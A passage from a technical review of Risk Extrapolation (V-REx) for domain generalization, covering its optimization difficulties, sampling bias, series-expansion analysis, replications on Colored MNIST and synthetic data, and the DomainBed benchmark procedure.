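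*Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2020) avoids this problem by applying regret to the features instead of the whole model. A predictor trained without one environment is compared with a predictor that has access to it, and both use the same features. In the chain, suppose the environment with label noise of 4 is held out. With $X_1$ as the only feature, both predictors have a coefficient of 1, so the regret is zero despite the extra noise. With $X_2$ alone, the coefficients are 2/3 and 5/6 and the regret is 0.17. With both features, the regret is 0.45. Features that carry no information also have zero regret, so the method must also minimize the risk. Like IRM, it tests whether the same final predictor is best in every environment, so it tolerates noisy labels that would mislead REx.

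## Does the penalty still act inside a deep network?

Even when equal risk picks out the right predictor, training still has to find it. The V-REx penalty changes a network through its gradient,

$$\nabla\bigl[\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)\bigr]=\frac{2\beta}{m}\sum_e (R_e-\bar R)\,\nabla R_e .$$

Each term in the penalty's gradient multiplies a gap in risk by the slope of a risk, so the gradient is weak whenever either factor is close to zero, whatever features the network uses. The gaps are tiny at the start of training, when the network gives every image a probability near 50%. Late in training, a large network may have memorized its training images, which makes both the gaps and the slopes tiny.

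### Too early and too late

Krueger and colleagues studied when to strengthen the penalty on Colored MNIST. At a chosen epoch, they sharply raised its weight and lowered the learning rate in proportion. Test accuracy was highest when they did this after about 100 epochs. A strong penalty before the network had learned useful features pushed it towards a constant prediction. Once the network had started to memorize the training data, the penalty no longer separated colour from shape.

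The V-REx penalty fell even during plain ERM training, when it was tracked but not added to the loss. This happened because the network had enough capacity to fit the training labels almost perfectly. The network still relied on colour, and its test accuracy was about 15% after the first few epochs.

Memorizing the training images can remove most of the variance that V-REx penalizes. For example, a colour rule that gives its answer a probability of 85% has log losses of 0.51 and 0.34 in the two training environments, a variance of 0.0075. If memorization reduces the losses to 0.010 and 0.005, the variance is about 0.000006, over a thousand times smaller. With $\beta=10{,}000$, the remaining gap between the losses still gives the environments weights of 26 and −24. But the network can close that gap by becoming slightly less confident about some memorized images, which need not change its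 predictions on new ones.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that in successful training, the network first learns predictive features and then selects the stable ones. They propose raising the penalty when the generalization gap opens, which is when accuracy on the training images rises above accuracy on held-out images from the same environments. This point is easy to recognize on Colored MNIST, because neither colour nor shape can give more than 85% accuracy on the pooled data. Before the gap opens, accuracy on uncoloured digits keeps improving under ERM, so the network is still learning about shape even though its predictions depend mostly on colour.

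The rule is attractive because it needs no data from the test environment. But the authors caution that they formed the hypothesis from these same training runs and that it needs testing on another task. In their reinforcement learning experiments, they chose the timing by trying three values on a development task.

### The landscape around a constant prediction

In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) use a problem with two input bits to explain why penalties fail when applied early in training. The first bit agrees with the label 90% of the time in both environments. The second agrees 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. They plot the penalties of V-REx, IRM and a third method, and all three are low wherever the network's outputs are close to zero, as they are in an untrained network.

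The V-REx penalty is simple enough here to write out. If the prediction is $sx_1+bx_2$, with $x_1$ the stable bit, the two squared-error risks differ by $0.8\,b\,(1-0.8s)$. Their variance is therefore

$$0.16\,b^2(1-0.8s)^2 .$$

The penalty is zero along the whole line $b=0$, which contains both the constant prediction and the best stable one, at $s=0.8$. It therefore doesn't oppose movement along the line, but it rises very steeply on either side. When the penalty is weighted by $\beta=10{,}000$ and added to the mean risk, the curvature at $s=0$ is about 3,200 across the line and 2 along it. Plain gradient descent with a fixed step small enough to avoid oscillating across the line would need about 3,700 steps to cover 90% of the distance to $s=0.8$. The Adam optimizer used in most of these experiments adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which probably helps. But in a network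 the steep direction combines many weights, and at first there may be no separate shape feature to strengthen.

### Sampling error in small batches

The penalty also depends on how precisely each training step measures the risks. Suppose that each of $m$ environments contributes $n$ examples to a batch, and that $\tau^2$ is the variance of the loss between examples in one environment. The measured risks then contain independent errors with variance $\tau^2/n$, and their expected variance is

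$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)]=\mathrm{Var}(R)+\frac{m-1}{m}\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}.$$

A perfect digit reader on Colored MNIST that gives its answer a probability of 75% has a log loss of 0.29 when the answer is right and 1.39 when it is wrong, so $\tau^2=0.226$. With 128 examples from each of the two environments, the bias is $\frac12\times0.226/128$, or about 0.0009, even though the true variance is zero. A real gap of 0.06 between the risks would add the same amount, so the sampling error is as large as the effect of a moderate reliance on colour.

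This bias remains after averaging over many batches, and it changes which model the penalty favours. The extra term penalizes variation in the loss between examples within an environment, and a model that always predicts 50% has no such variation. With $\beta=10{,}000$, the bias adds 8.8 to the digit reader's objective, while reading digits lowers the sum of the risks by only 0.26. The best digit reader under this objective gives its answers a probability of only 50.8%. Its answers are still right 75% of the time, but even a weak colour signal could change them.

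Noise also distorts the weights on the environments. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that the better-performing invariant models tend to use penalty weights above 100, at which training raises the loss in environments with below-average risk. It argues that only features useful in every environment survive this. In the mean-based version of V-REx, an environment's weight turns negative when its risk is more than $1/(2\beta)$ below the average, which is 0.005 at $\beta=100$. For the digit reader with batches of 128, chance alone produces a gap that large in about 87% of batches, so most training steps would raise the loss in an environment picked at random.

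This problem is much smaller in many Colored MNIST experiments because they use full batches. With 25,000 images per environment, the bias is about 200 times smaller than with 128. Full batches are impractical on larger tasks. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images, Zhang and colleagues trained on three hospitals with batches of 32. If each hospital supplied a third of a batch and the loss had a standard deviation of 0.5, the hospitals' batch losses would typically be spread by about 0.12 even if their risks were equal.

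One could remove the bias by splitting each environment's batch in half, estimating each gap separately on each half, and multiplying the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so they average to zero in the product. But the penalty would be noisier and sometimes negative.

### Expanding the objective around an unused feature

Even with exact risks and no memorization, V-REx may leave the model partly reliant on a spurious feature. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) calculate how much reliance remains by expanding training objectives as a series around the point where the model does not use the feature. The approach comes from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which uses the first few terms of such a series to describe how a magnet loses its magnetism.

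Their basic model predicts $bx$ from a single feature $x$. The coefficient is a product of two weights, $b=w\theta$, like a path through a two-layer network. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk in environment $e$ is

$$R_e=r_e-c_e b+\tfrac12 q_e b^2 .$$

Here $r_e$ is the risk without the feature, $c_e=\mathbb E_e[xY]$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, and $q_e=\mathbb E_e[x^2]$ is its mean square. There is also a small cost on large weights (*weight decay*), $\frac{\mu}{2}(w^2+\theta^2)$. Near zero, the average objective is

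$$\bar r-\bar c\,w\theta+\tfrac{\mu}{2}(w^2+\theta^2)$$

plus smaller terms. The feature can grow from zero only if $|\bar c|$ exceeds $\mu$, so that the gain in prediction outweighs the weight decay.

The V-REx penalty is $\beta$ times

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Var}(R)={}&\mathrm{Var}(r)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)\,b+\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Cov}(r,q)\bigr]b^2\\&-\mathrm{Cov}(c,q)\,b^3+\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(q)\,b^4 .\end{aligned}$$

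If the risks without the feature are equal, both terms containing $r$ disappear except for the constant, which is zero. The first term left is $\mathrm{Var}(c)\,b^2$. Since $b=w\theta$, this term is of fourth order in the weights, while the gain from using the feature is of second order. For small enough weights, the gain always wins, so no finite penalty can stop the shortcut from starting to grow. If $q_e$ is also the same everywhere, the shortcut settles at

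$$|b|=\frac{|\bar c|-\mu}{\bar q+2\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(c)}.$$

(This uses the version of V-REx based on the mean, as do the other examples in this subsection.)

Other penalties have a second-order term. A simple one is *mean matching*, which penalizes differences between environments in the average value of a learned feature. The learned feature is $wx$, so the penalty is proportional to $w^2$ and raises the cost of the first weight even when the second is zero. For a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, the coefficient is

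$$|b|=\frac{|\bar c|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda)}}{\bar q},$$

and it reaches exactly zero at $\lambda=\bar c^2/\mu-\mu$. The table compares this with a fourth-order penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}b^2$, using one of the paper's settings ($\bar c=0.5$, $\bar q=2.25$ and $\mu=0.2$). For V-REx, $\lambda$ corresponds to $2\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(c)$.

| λ | Coefficient, second-order penalty | Coefficient, fourth-order penalty (V-REx) |
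|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

The coefficient under V-REx falls roughly as $1/\beta$. In the earlier chain with one cause and one effect, it fell more slowly, as $1/\beta^{1/3}$. Only the noise in the effect varied in that chain, so $c_e$ was the same in both environments and only the last term of the expansion, $\frac14\mathrm{Var}(q)\,b^4$, remained.

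The penalty can leave some weight on colour without harming the predicted labels. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with half the squared error as the loss, colour and shape have equal coefficients of 0.4 at $\beta=31.25$. Above that value, shape determines every predicted label, and the remaining weight on colour affects only the model's confidence.

A finite penalty strong enough to remove a shortcut can also remove a stable feature. Mean matching penalizes any feature whose average changes between environments, even if its relation to the label is stable, like smoking in the earlier hospital example. V-REx responds to such a change only through its effect on the risk. Wang, He and Cui describe a range of penalty strengths that remove the shortcut but keep the stable feature. This range exists only if the stable feature predicts the label well relative to how much it varies between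 environments.

### Unequal starting risks

If the environments have different risks without the feature, V-REx gains a second-order term, $-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)\,w\theta$, which can have either sign. The penalty favors a shortcut that is more useful in the harder environments, because it narrows the gap in risk, but works from the start against one that is more useful in the easier environments, because it widens the gap.

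Consider an example with two environments, where $c_e$ is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other, $q_e=1$ in both, and $\mu=0.2$. In the first case, the risks without the shortcut are 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, so the shortcut helps more where the task is harder. The coefficient is then 0.5 at every $\beta$, because ERM's coefficient already makes the two risks equal and the V-REx penalty doesn't change it.

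With the two starting risks swapped, the shortcut vanishes completely at $\beta=50$ and stays unused up to $\beta=90$. Above 90 it returns with the opposite sign, and its coefficient approaches −0.5 as the penalty grows. The model uses the shortcut backwards because this raises the risk more in the easier environment. The same problem of unequally hard environments can therefore arise as soon as a feature starts to form.

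### Tests of the expansion

Wang, He and Cui tested these predictions in the two-weight model and then in ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers. The simulated data had a stable feature, a shortcut and four noise inputs. V-REx reduced the shortcut gradually, mean matching suppressed it at a finite penalty strength, and group DRO left a constant amount. Near the point where the shortcut vanishes, training slowed sharply under the second-order penalties but not the fourth-order ones, at least in the two-weight model.

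Sampling error mattered here too, because the stable feature's sample averages differed between environments even though its true average was the same. With 256 examples per environment and $\lambda=100$, mean matching put a penalty of 2.86 on the stable feature's weight, compared with 0.2 from ordinary weight decay. With 8,192 examples per environment, the mean-matching penalty was 0.05.

A further test used MNIST digits with 25% of the labels flipped and a bright marker in one corner as the shortcut. The marker's correlation with the label averaged 0.70 over four training environments and was −0.70 at test. Every network started from random weights with a constant penalty, and each update used 128 images per environment. The scores below are AUCs, the chance that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. Because of the flipped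 labels, a model that identified every digit correctly would score 0.75 in the last column.

| Training images | Method (penalty weight) | Response to marker, relative to ERM | Score on true digit classes | Score with marker reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same digits in every environment | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same digits in every environment | V-REx (30,000) | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same digits in every environment | Mean matching (1,000,000) | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
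| Different digits in each environment | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different digits in each environment | V-REx (1,000) | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |

V-REx did very well when every environment had the same digits, even with no delay in applying the penalty. This seems to contradict the results on Colored MNIST. But each environment's batch also contained the same digits with the same flipped labels, which never happens with real environments. Most of the sampling error therefore cancelled in the differences between risks, and learning to recognize digits hardly affected the penalty.

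With different digits, the five V-REx runs scored between 0.505 and 0.637. The network responded to the marker only 9% as strongly as under ERM, but this was enough to spoil many rankings because its scores for different digits had also moved closer together. Batch noise also pulls the scores together in the calculation above, but it may not be the whole explanation, because each environment had only a quarter as many images in this version. Mean matching was even less consistent between runs, and some of its networks became much worse at reading digits.

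The formulas are exact only for the two-weight model with squared error. For other networks they describe small coefficients near the starting point, and they match the ReLU networks only qualitatively. The formulas describe where training settles once features are available, so they can't show whether a network finds the stable feature.

### Starting from better features

Zhang and colleagues tested how much V-REx and eight other methods depend on the network's initial weights. On Colored MNIST, all nine failed when trained from random weights, at each of five penalty strengths. Training first with ERM helped, but the best number of epochs varied, and too many could lower final accuracy by more than 20%. V-REx reached 53.1% from random weights and 69.3% after the best number of ERM epochs, which they chose using test data. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* found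 the same pattern for V-REx and IRM, and notes that a phase of ERM serves the same purpose as the delayed penalties in earlier papers.

They also trained networks on digits without colour, which gave a nearly ideal starting point, and then applied the largest penalty in their search. Test accuracy gradually fell as the networks began to use colour. The expansion predicts some of this drift, because the risks are equal at the ideal solution and the V-REx penalty therefore has zero gradient there, while using a little colour still lowers the ordinary loss. But this effect should be tiny at a penalty weight of 100,000, so memorization or another equal-risk solution probably contributes. Penalties that are too strong for training from random weights can therefore still be too weak to keep a network at a good solution.

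Their remedy is to give the network a varied set of features before applying any penalty. The procedure, which they call Bonsai, has four steps:

1. Train a network normally and separate the training examples it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network to minimize its highest loss over these groups, so that it can't succeed with the first network's features alone.
3. Repeat if necessary, adding the new network's right and wrong groups.
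4. Train one network whose features can reproduce the answers of all the earlier ones, with a separate linear output for each.

One can then apply V-REx to the whole network or freeze the features and train only the final layer.

| Colored MNIST test accuracy (%) | Random start | After ERM | Bonsai features | Bonsai features, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.3 | 27.3 | 43.4 | 35.6 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 69.9 |

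The last column is the clearest evidence that the penalty can work in a network. Both methods select from the same features, and V-REx selects far better than ERM. Freezing the features also removes most of the danger of memorization, since a linear layer on a few hundred features can't fit 50,000 images with randomly flipped labels. V-REx still beat ERM, 84.0% to 71.7%, when the noise was changed so that shape predicted the label better than colour.

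On Camelyon17, accuracy depended on the features rather than the penalty. With frozen features from two rounds of Bonsai, V-REx reached 77.9% on a new hospital and ERM reached 78.2%. With frozen ERM features, V-REx reached only 69.6% and varied by about 10 points between runs. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against a suggestion by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski that ERM may already learn enough features for new environments. A third round of Bonsai lowered V-REx to 72.7%, because the added features were weaker and the final network had to represent them all. The two-round features also made V-REx easier to tune, because its accuracy changed smoothly with the penalty weight, whereas after ordinary ERM training it changed erratically.

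## Controlled experiments and replications

The clearest tests of REx use data in which the researchers planted the spurious feature themselves, so they know what the model should ignore. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues report these accuracies, with the two training environments combined in the first column:

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
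| Group DRO | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| Greyscale model | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Perfect digit reader | 75 | 75 |

The greyscale model never sees colour, so its accuracy is a realistic ceiling. V-REx comes within 4.3 points of it. V-REx beats IRM by 1.8 points, less than the spread in IRM's results, and the paper describes the three penalized methods as performing similarly. ERM and group DRO both exceed 85% on the training images, so they must have memorized some of them.

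We can estimate how much V-REx relied on colour, which agrees with the label in 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Suppose the network's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label is the same in both sets, and likewise for the other images. Its training and test accuracies then imply that it is right on 72.1% of the images whose colour agrees and 68.3% of the others. The same calculation gives a gap of 5.2 points for IRM and 8.4 for MM-REx. If colour agreed with the label half of the time, V-REx would score about 70.2%. Roughly two thirds of its shortfall against the greyscale model therefore comes from recognizing digits less accurately, and the rest comes from relying on colour.

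These results depended on information from the test environment. Krueger and colleagues took all their settings from Arjovsky and colleagues and replaced only the penalty. *DivIL* (2025) uses the same settings for its own runs of V-REx and lists them as 390 hidden units, 501 training steps, and a penalty weight of about 91,257 that applies after 190 steps. They came from a random search over 50 combinations for IRM. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some of their Colored MNIST results involved tuning on the test set, and this search is the likely source, since they did no tuning of their own for this table. The comparison is still reasonably fair to IRM, because the settings were tuned for IRM.

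### Adding covariate shift to Colored MNIST

The paper's stronger claim is that V-REx beats IRM when the mix of inputs also differs between the training environments. To test this, Krueger and colleagues built three variants of Colored MNIST, each with a setting $p$ that controls how much the environments overlap. At $p=0$ the environments share no digits or no shades of colour, depending on the variant, and the overlap grows as $p$ rises towards 0.5.

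| Variant | What p sets | Value of p | V-REx settings above 50% accuracy | IRM settings above 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Share of digits 0 to 4 | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Digit imbalance | Share of digits 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 0 and 5 removed | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0 |
| Colour imbalance | Share of the first of two shades of red, and of green | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0 |

With the inherited settings and three runs at each value of $p$, V-REx beat IRM in all three variants. MM-REx had larger standard errors than V-REx. A second experiment tested whether poor settings explained IRM's results. At each value of $p$, it used 340 random combinations of network size, learning rate, weight decay, training length, and the strength and timing of the penalty. The last two columns of the table give the share of combinations that did better than guessing on the test environment.

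The difference is unlikely to be chance, because IRM's zero successes in 340 attempts put its success rate below about 0.9% with 95% confidence. But V-REx's rates correspond to only about 15, 80 and 7 working combinations out of 340, and "working" means only an accuracy above 50%, when a model that recognized every digit correctly would get 75%. Settings picked at random from these ranges would fail with V-REx between 76% and 98% of the time.

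An appendix adds the requirement that training accuracy be higher than test accuracy. This excludes networks that have learned the opposite of the colour rule, which scores 90% at test but only 15% in training. V-REx produced such networks more often than IRM did. For $p$ above 0.5, a range the main plots leave out, IRM often did better than V-REx, with a larger share of its settings passing.

The extreme case of $p=0$ suggests why IRM failed completely at small values of $p$. In this case, a network can identify the environment from the image itself, then predict the label from colour with 80% confidence in one environment and 90% in the other. These are the correct probabilities for a rule based on colour, so rescaling the output wouldn't improve the predictions in either environment, and IRM's penalty is zero. V-REx does penalize this rule, because its log loss is 0.50 in the first environment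 and 0.33 in the second.

However, even V-REx's principle of choosing the lowest risk among equal-risk predictors favours colour over shape here. If a network that relies on colour lowers its confidence in the easier environment from 90% to about 64%, its loss is 0.50 in both environments, while a perfect digit reader's loss is 0.56. This adjustment is easiest in the colour variant, where the network only has to recognise a shade. That may be why V-REx succeeded least often there, even though the reported value of $p$ is less extreme than for the other two variants.

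The variants also favour REx because every digit has the same label noise, so a classifier that reads every digit correctly has the same risk whatever the mix of digits. In the earlier test by Wong and colleagues, where some digits were noisier than others, V-REx did no better than IRM. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that V-REx can do better than IRM under covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but their average difficulty doesn't.

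### Simulated robots

Krueger and colleagues also tested REx in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. They used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. They added noise to the agent's readings of the robot's state $s$. They also gave it clean copies of one or two of the state's components, multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$. The agent therefore observed

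$$o = (s+\epsilon,\ \eta s'),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $s'$ contains the copied components. The factor was 1 and 2 in the two training environments and 3 at test. The copies are more informative than the noisy readings, but what they mean depends on the environment.

The agent used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a network that predicted the next three rewards from the next three actions. The authors chose a penalty weight of 1, applied after 10,000 iterations, by tuning on a task in which a cart has to swing up a pole. They kept these settings for two other tasks, making a two-legged robot walk and making a mechanical finger spin an object, which is better practice than tuning on the tasks used for evaluation. REx outperformed both IRM and ERM over ten runs on each, but the paper gives the results only as learning curves.

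The authors conclude that REx's robustness to covariate shift outweighed its weakness with varying noise. The experiment doesn't separate those two effects, and a linear version of the problem suggests that equal risk alone wouldn't remove the copied features. Suppose that a model has to predict a single component $s$ with variance 1 from a noisy reading, whose noise also has variance 1, and a scaled copy. If the prediction is $a(s+\epsilon)+c\,\eta s$, the mean squared error is

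$$(1-a-c\eta)^2+a^2 .$$

| Predictor | Error at η = 1 | Error at η = 2 | Error at η = 3 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (a = 0.09, c = 0.55) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Lowest equal risk (a = 0.1, c = 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Noisy reading only (a = 0.5, c = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The equal-risk predictor is too low at $\eta=1$ and too high by the same amount at $\eta=2$. It keeps the copied feature and does worse than ERM at test, because $\eta=3$ isn't an extrapolation of the training environments in the sense that REx requires. Weights of −1 and 2 on the training environments give the right average scale, −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, but the squared scales combine to −1 + 2 × 4 = 7, and the test environment's squared scale is 9. This calculation doesn't contradict the reported gain, because the actual networks were nonlinear and the penalty was moderate. But it leaves open whether the gain came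 from ignoring the copied features.

### An independent study on synthetic regression

The most detailed independent test is Hofland's (2022) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Understanding Risk Extrapolation (REx) and when it finds Invariant Relationships*. Hofland compared V-REx, IRM and ERM on simulated data with five causes of the label and five possibly spurious features. The inputs' own noise had a scale $e$ of 0.2 and 2 in the two main training environments and 5 at test. The label's noise was the same in every environment, as REx's theory requires.

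The study covers four kinds of shift:

- **Covariate:** the spurious features have no connection to the label.
- **Confounded:** a hidden variable affects both sets of features and the label.
- **Anti-causal:** the label causes the spurious features.
- **Hybrid:** the hidden variable and the anti-causal effect are both present.

Hofland measured the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients, which should be 1 for the causes and 0 for the spurious features. With 2,000 samples per environment, the averages over ten repetitions were:

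| Shift | REx | IRM | ERM, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Confounded | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Anti-causal | 0.0065 | 0.0011 | 0.0089 |
| Hybrid | 0.0051 | 0.0073 | 0.0142 |

At face value, ERM was best under covariate shift, IRM under anti-causal shift and REx under hybrid shift. On the project poster, Hofland says that the non-hybrid shifts generally favour IRM and ERM.

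The ERM figures can't be right as a baseline, however. The anti-causal case is the chain $X_1\to Y\to X_2$ from earlier, with a label noise of 1 and a variance of $e^2$ for the other two noise terms. ERM's coefficient on each spurious feature should therefore be

$$\frac{1}{1+\overline{e^2}},$$

where $\overline{e^2}$ is the average of $e^2$ over the environments used for training. For scales of 0.2 and 2, this gives a coefficient of 0.33 and a squared error of 0.11, twelve times the published value. If the test environment is included in the training data, the squared error is 0.0088, almost exactly the published 0.0089. The same thing happens with seven training environments. The formula gives 0.15 without the test environment and 0.033 with it, and the thesis reports 0.0324. So Hofland's code almost certainly fitted ERM to the test environment as well.

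This also explains why ERM appears to win under covariate shift. In that setting, the squared error of least squares is inversely proportional to the sum of $e^2$ over the environments. Adding the test environment raises that sum from 4.04 to 29.04, which would make the error about seven times smaller. ERM's published error is about six times smaller than the other methods'. In a version where both training environments have a scale of 0.2, adding the test environment should make the error about 310 times smaller, and the published errors are 0.0002 for ERM and 0.0658 for REx.

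REx and IRM were equally good under pure covariate shift. This doesn't conflict with the original paper, because a linear model has all the capacity this task needs. The anti-causal case is a closer test of the paper's claim about combined shifts, because the causes and the spurious features both change in scale. IRM's error in that case was about a sixth of REx's. REx's advantage in the hybrid case, 0.0051 (± 0.0006) against 0.0073 (± 0.0014), is within the margin of error.

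### Sample size and distance between environments

Under anti-causal shift, REx improved much more slowly than IRM as the samples grew:

| Samples per environment | REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0507 | 0.0411 |
| 200 | 0.0183 | 0.0127 |
| 500 | 0.0107 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000 | 0.0082 | 0.0024 |
| 2,000 | 0.0065 | 0.0011 |

When the sample size increased from 200 to 2,000, IRM's error fell by a factor of 11.5 and REx's by a factor of 2.8. The thesis doesn't discuss this difference, but the difference fits the earlier calculation for the chain, which implies that ten times the data reduces REx's squared error by a factor of only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

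REx did much better than IRM when the training environments were similar. Hofland kept one scale at 0.2 and varied the other, with 1,000 samples per environment. The second column below shows the error that ERM should have had on the same data, calculated with the formula above.

| Difference in scale | ERM on the training data (calculated) | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
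| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.774 | 0.317 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.625 | 0.106 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.230 | 0.032 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

When the environments do not differ, both methods do about as badly as ERM, because their penalties rely on differences between environments. At a difference of 0.4, REx has removed most of the error while IRM has removed little. IRM overtakes REx at 1.0. Part of REx's advantage may come from the choice of penalty weights. Hofland tried weights of 1 to 100,000 for REx but only 0 to 0.1 for IRM, which may be too weak to detect small differences. In Colored MNIST tests of IRM and ERM, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* likewise finds that IRM's worst-group accuracy benefits more than ERM's when the colour correlation varies more between environments.

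Adding environments between the two extremes did little to help REx. Under anti-causal shift, its error rose from 0.0082 with two training environments to 0.0120 with seven. IRM's error rose from 0.0024 with two to 0.0326 with five, then fell to 0.0185 with seven. Hofland concludes that REx depends mainly on the two most different environments. ERM's error also rose. Hofland counts this in REx's favour, but the test environment's share of ERM's data fell from a third to an eighth as environments were added.

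For both REx and IRM, Hofland chose the penalty weight that worked best in the test environment, and acknowledged that this doesn't fully match the problem of generalizing to an unknown environment. The reported errors are therefore lower than a user without test data should expect.

### Later tests with planted features

There appears to be no dedicated reproducibility report on REx, so the remaining evidence comes from papers that run V-REx as a comparison. The Colored MNIST result is repeatable, and the reruns described earlier reached 69.3% and 71.6% when V-REx followed a phase of ordinary training.

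Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) ran a tougher test in *GRIT*, choosing the settings without using the reversed colours. In their validation images, the colour disagreed with the label 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, compared with 90% in the test images. They trained only a linear classifier on fixed features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. This largely avoids the memorization problem.

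They were mainly interested in a different source of information, pairs of images that differ only in the spurious feature. GRIT finds the directions in which the features of paired images differ and removes those directions before training. On Colored MNIST it used 256 pairs showing the same digit in both colours, and on Waterbirds 240 pairs showing the same bird on land and on water. The table gives averages over ten runs. Fishr matches the variance of gradients across environments.

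| Method | Colored MNIST, test (%) | Colored MNIST with GRIT (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds with GRIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0 | 67.9 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 30.9 | 68.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 |
| V-REx | 54.8 | 68.2 | 48.3 | 81.0 |
| IRM | 59.9 | 70.3 | 47.8 | 78.8 |
| Fishr | 65.3 | 68.9 | 47.2 | 80.8 |

V-REx still beats ERM by a wide margin on Colored MNIST, but its accuracy is well below the 68.7% in the original paper and lower than that of both IRM and Fishr. The features allow higher accuracy, since ERM reaches 67.9% with them once GRIT has removed the colour directions. Colour still predicts the label more accurately than shape in two of the three validation environments, so the validation images give only weak evidence against a model that partly uses colour. This may partly explain V-REx's lower accuracy. With GRIT, V-REx has almost no advantage over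 ERM on this task.

On Waterbirds without GRIT, V-REx did worse than ERM. Bai and colleagues used the background as the environment for V-REx, but they also gave group DRO the type of bird in each training picture. About 98% of the training pictures on land show landbirds, so land is the easier environment for a model that relies on background. V-REx therefore gives less weight to land pictures, including the 56 of waterbirds, which such a model gets wrong. The two backgrounds can therefore have equal risk even when risk differs greatly between groups within one of them.

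With the background directions removed, V-REx beat ERM by 11 points. A likely explanation is that the two environments now roughly correspond to the two classes, since 85% of the pictures on water show waterbirds. Equalizing the risks would then help by making up for the shortage of waterbirds in the training data, not by finding a stable feature.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) adds a REx penalty, either variance or minimax, to IRM and to a variant called BIRM. On Colored MNIST, the variance penalty raised IRM's accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1% and BIRM's from 66.5% to 69.0%. The minimax penalty raised IRM's to 66.8% but left BIRM's about the same, at 66.2%. On CFMNIST, the variance penalty raised accuracy by half a point or less, and the minimax penalty lowered it for both methods. The variance penalty did better than the minimax penalty in all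 four comparisons, in line with V-REx's small lead over MM-REx in the original experiments.

In all these tests, the spurious feature is separate from the stable one. Wang, He and Cui tested a harder case, where the stable information lay in a combination of two features and a third feature was a shortcut. The average of each of the two features shifted between environments, but the shifts cancelled when the features were combined. Penalizing each feature separately removed the shortcut but also destroyed the useful combination. Penalties that accounted for how the features shift together kept the combination, but the researchers had to supply the true pattern of shifts. Without it, the standard training objectives did not consistently remove the shortcut and keep the combination.

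## Benchmarks on natural data and the choice of settings

In the controlled experiments, researchers planted the spurious feature themselves, and most of them used the test environment to help tune the penalty. Someone with photographs from four sources doesn't know which features are spurious, or whether any are, and has to choose a penalty weight without labels from the environment where they will use the model. Under these conditions, V-REx and ordinary training usually score about the same.

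### DomainBed

Most of the evidence comes from DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built it because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules, and some hadn't said how they tuned. Two of its seven datasets are artificial: Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST (digits turned by six angles). The other five are image collections: VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles), TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from several camera locations) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles).

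The procedure for each method is:

1. Hold out one environment for testing and train on the others.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings and train a network with each.
3. Pick one of the 20 networks by a fixed selection rule and record its accuracy in the held-out environment.
4. Do the same with every other environment held out, and average the results.
5. Repeat everything three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits.

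The first study compared nine methods and trained 45,900 networks. For the image collections, it used ResNet-50, a fairly large network for 2020, and varied the training images by cropping, flipping and recolouring them.

DomainBed offers three selection rules:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on images set aside from the training environments.
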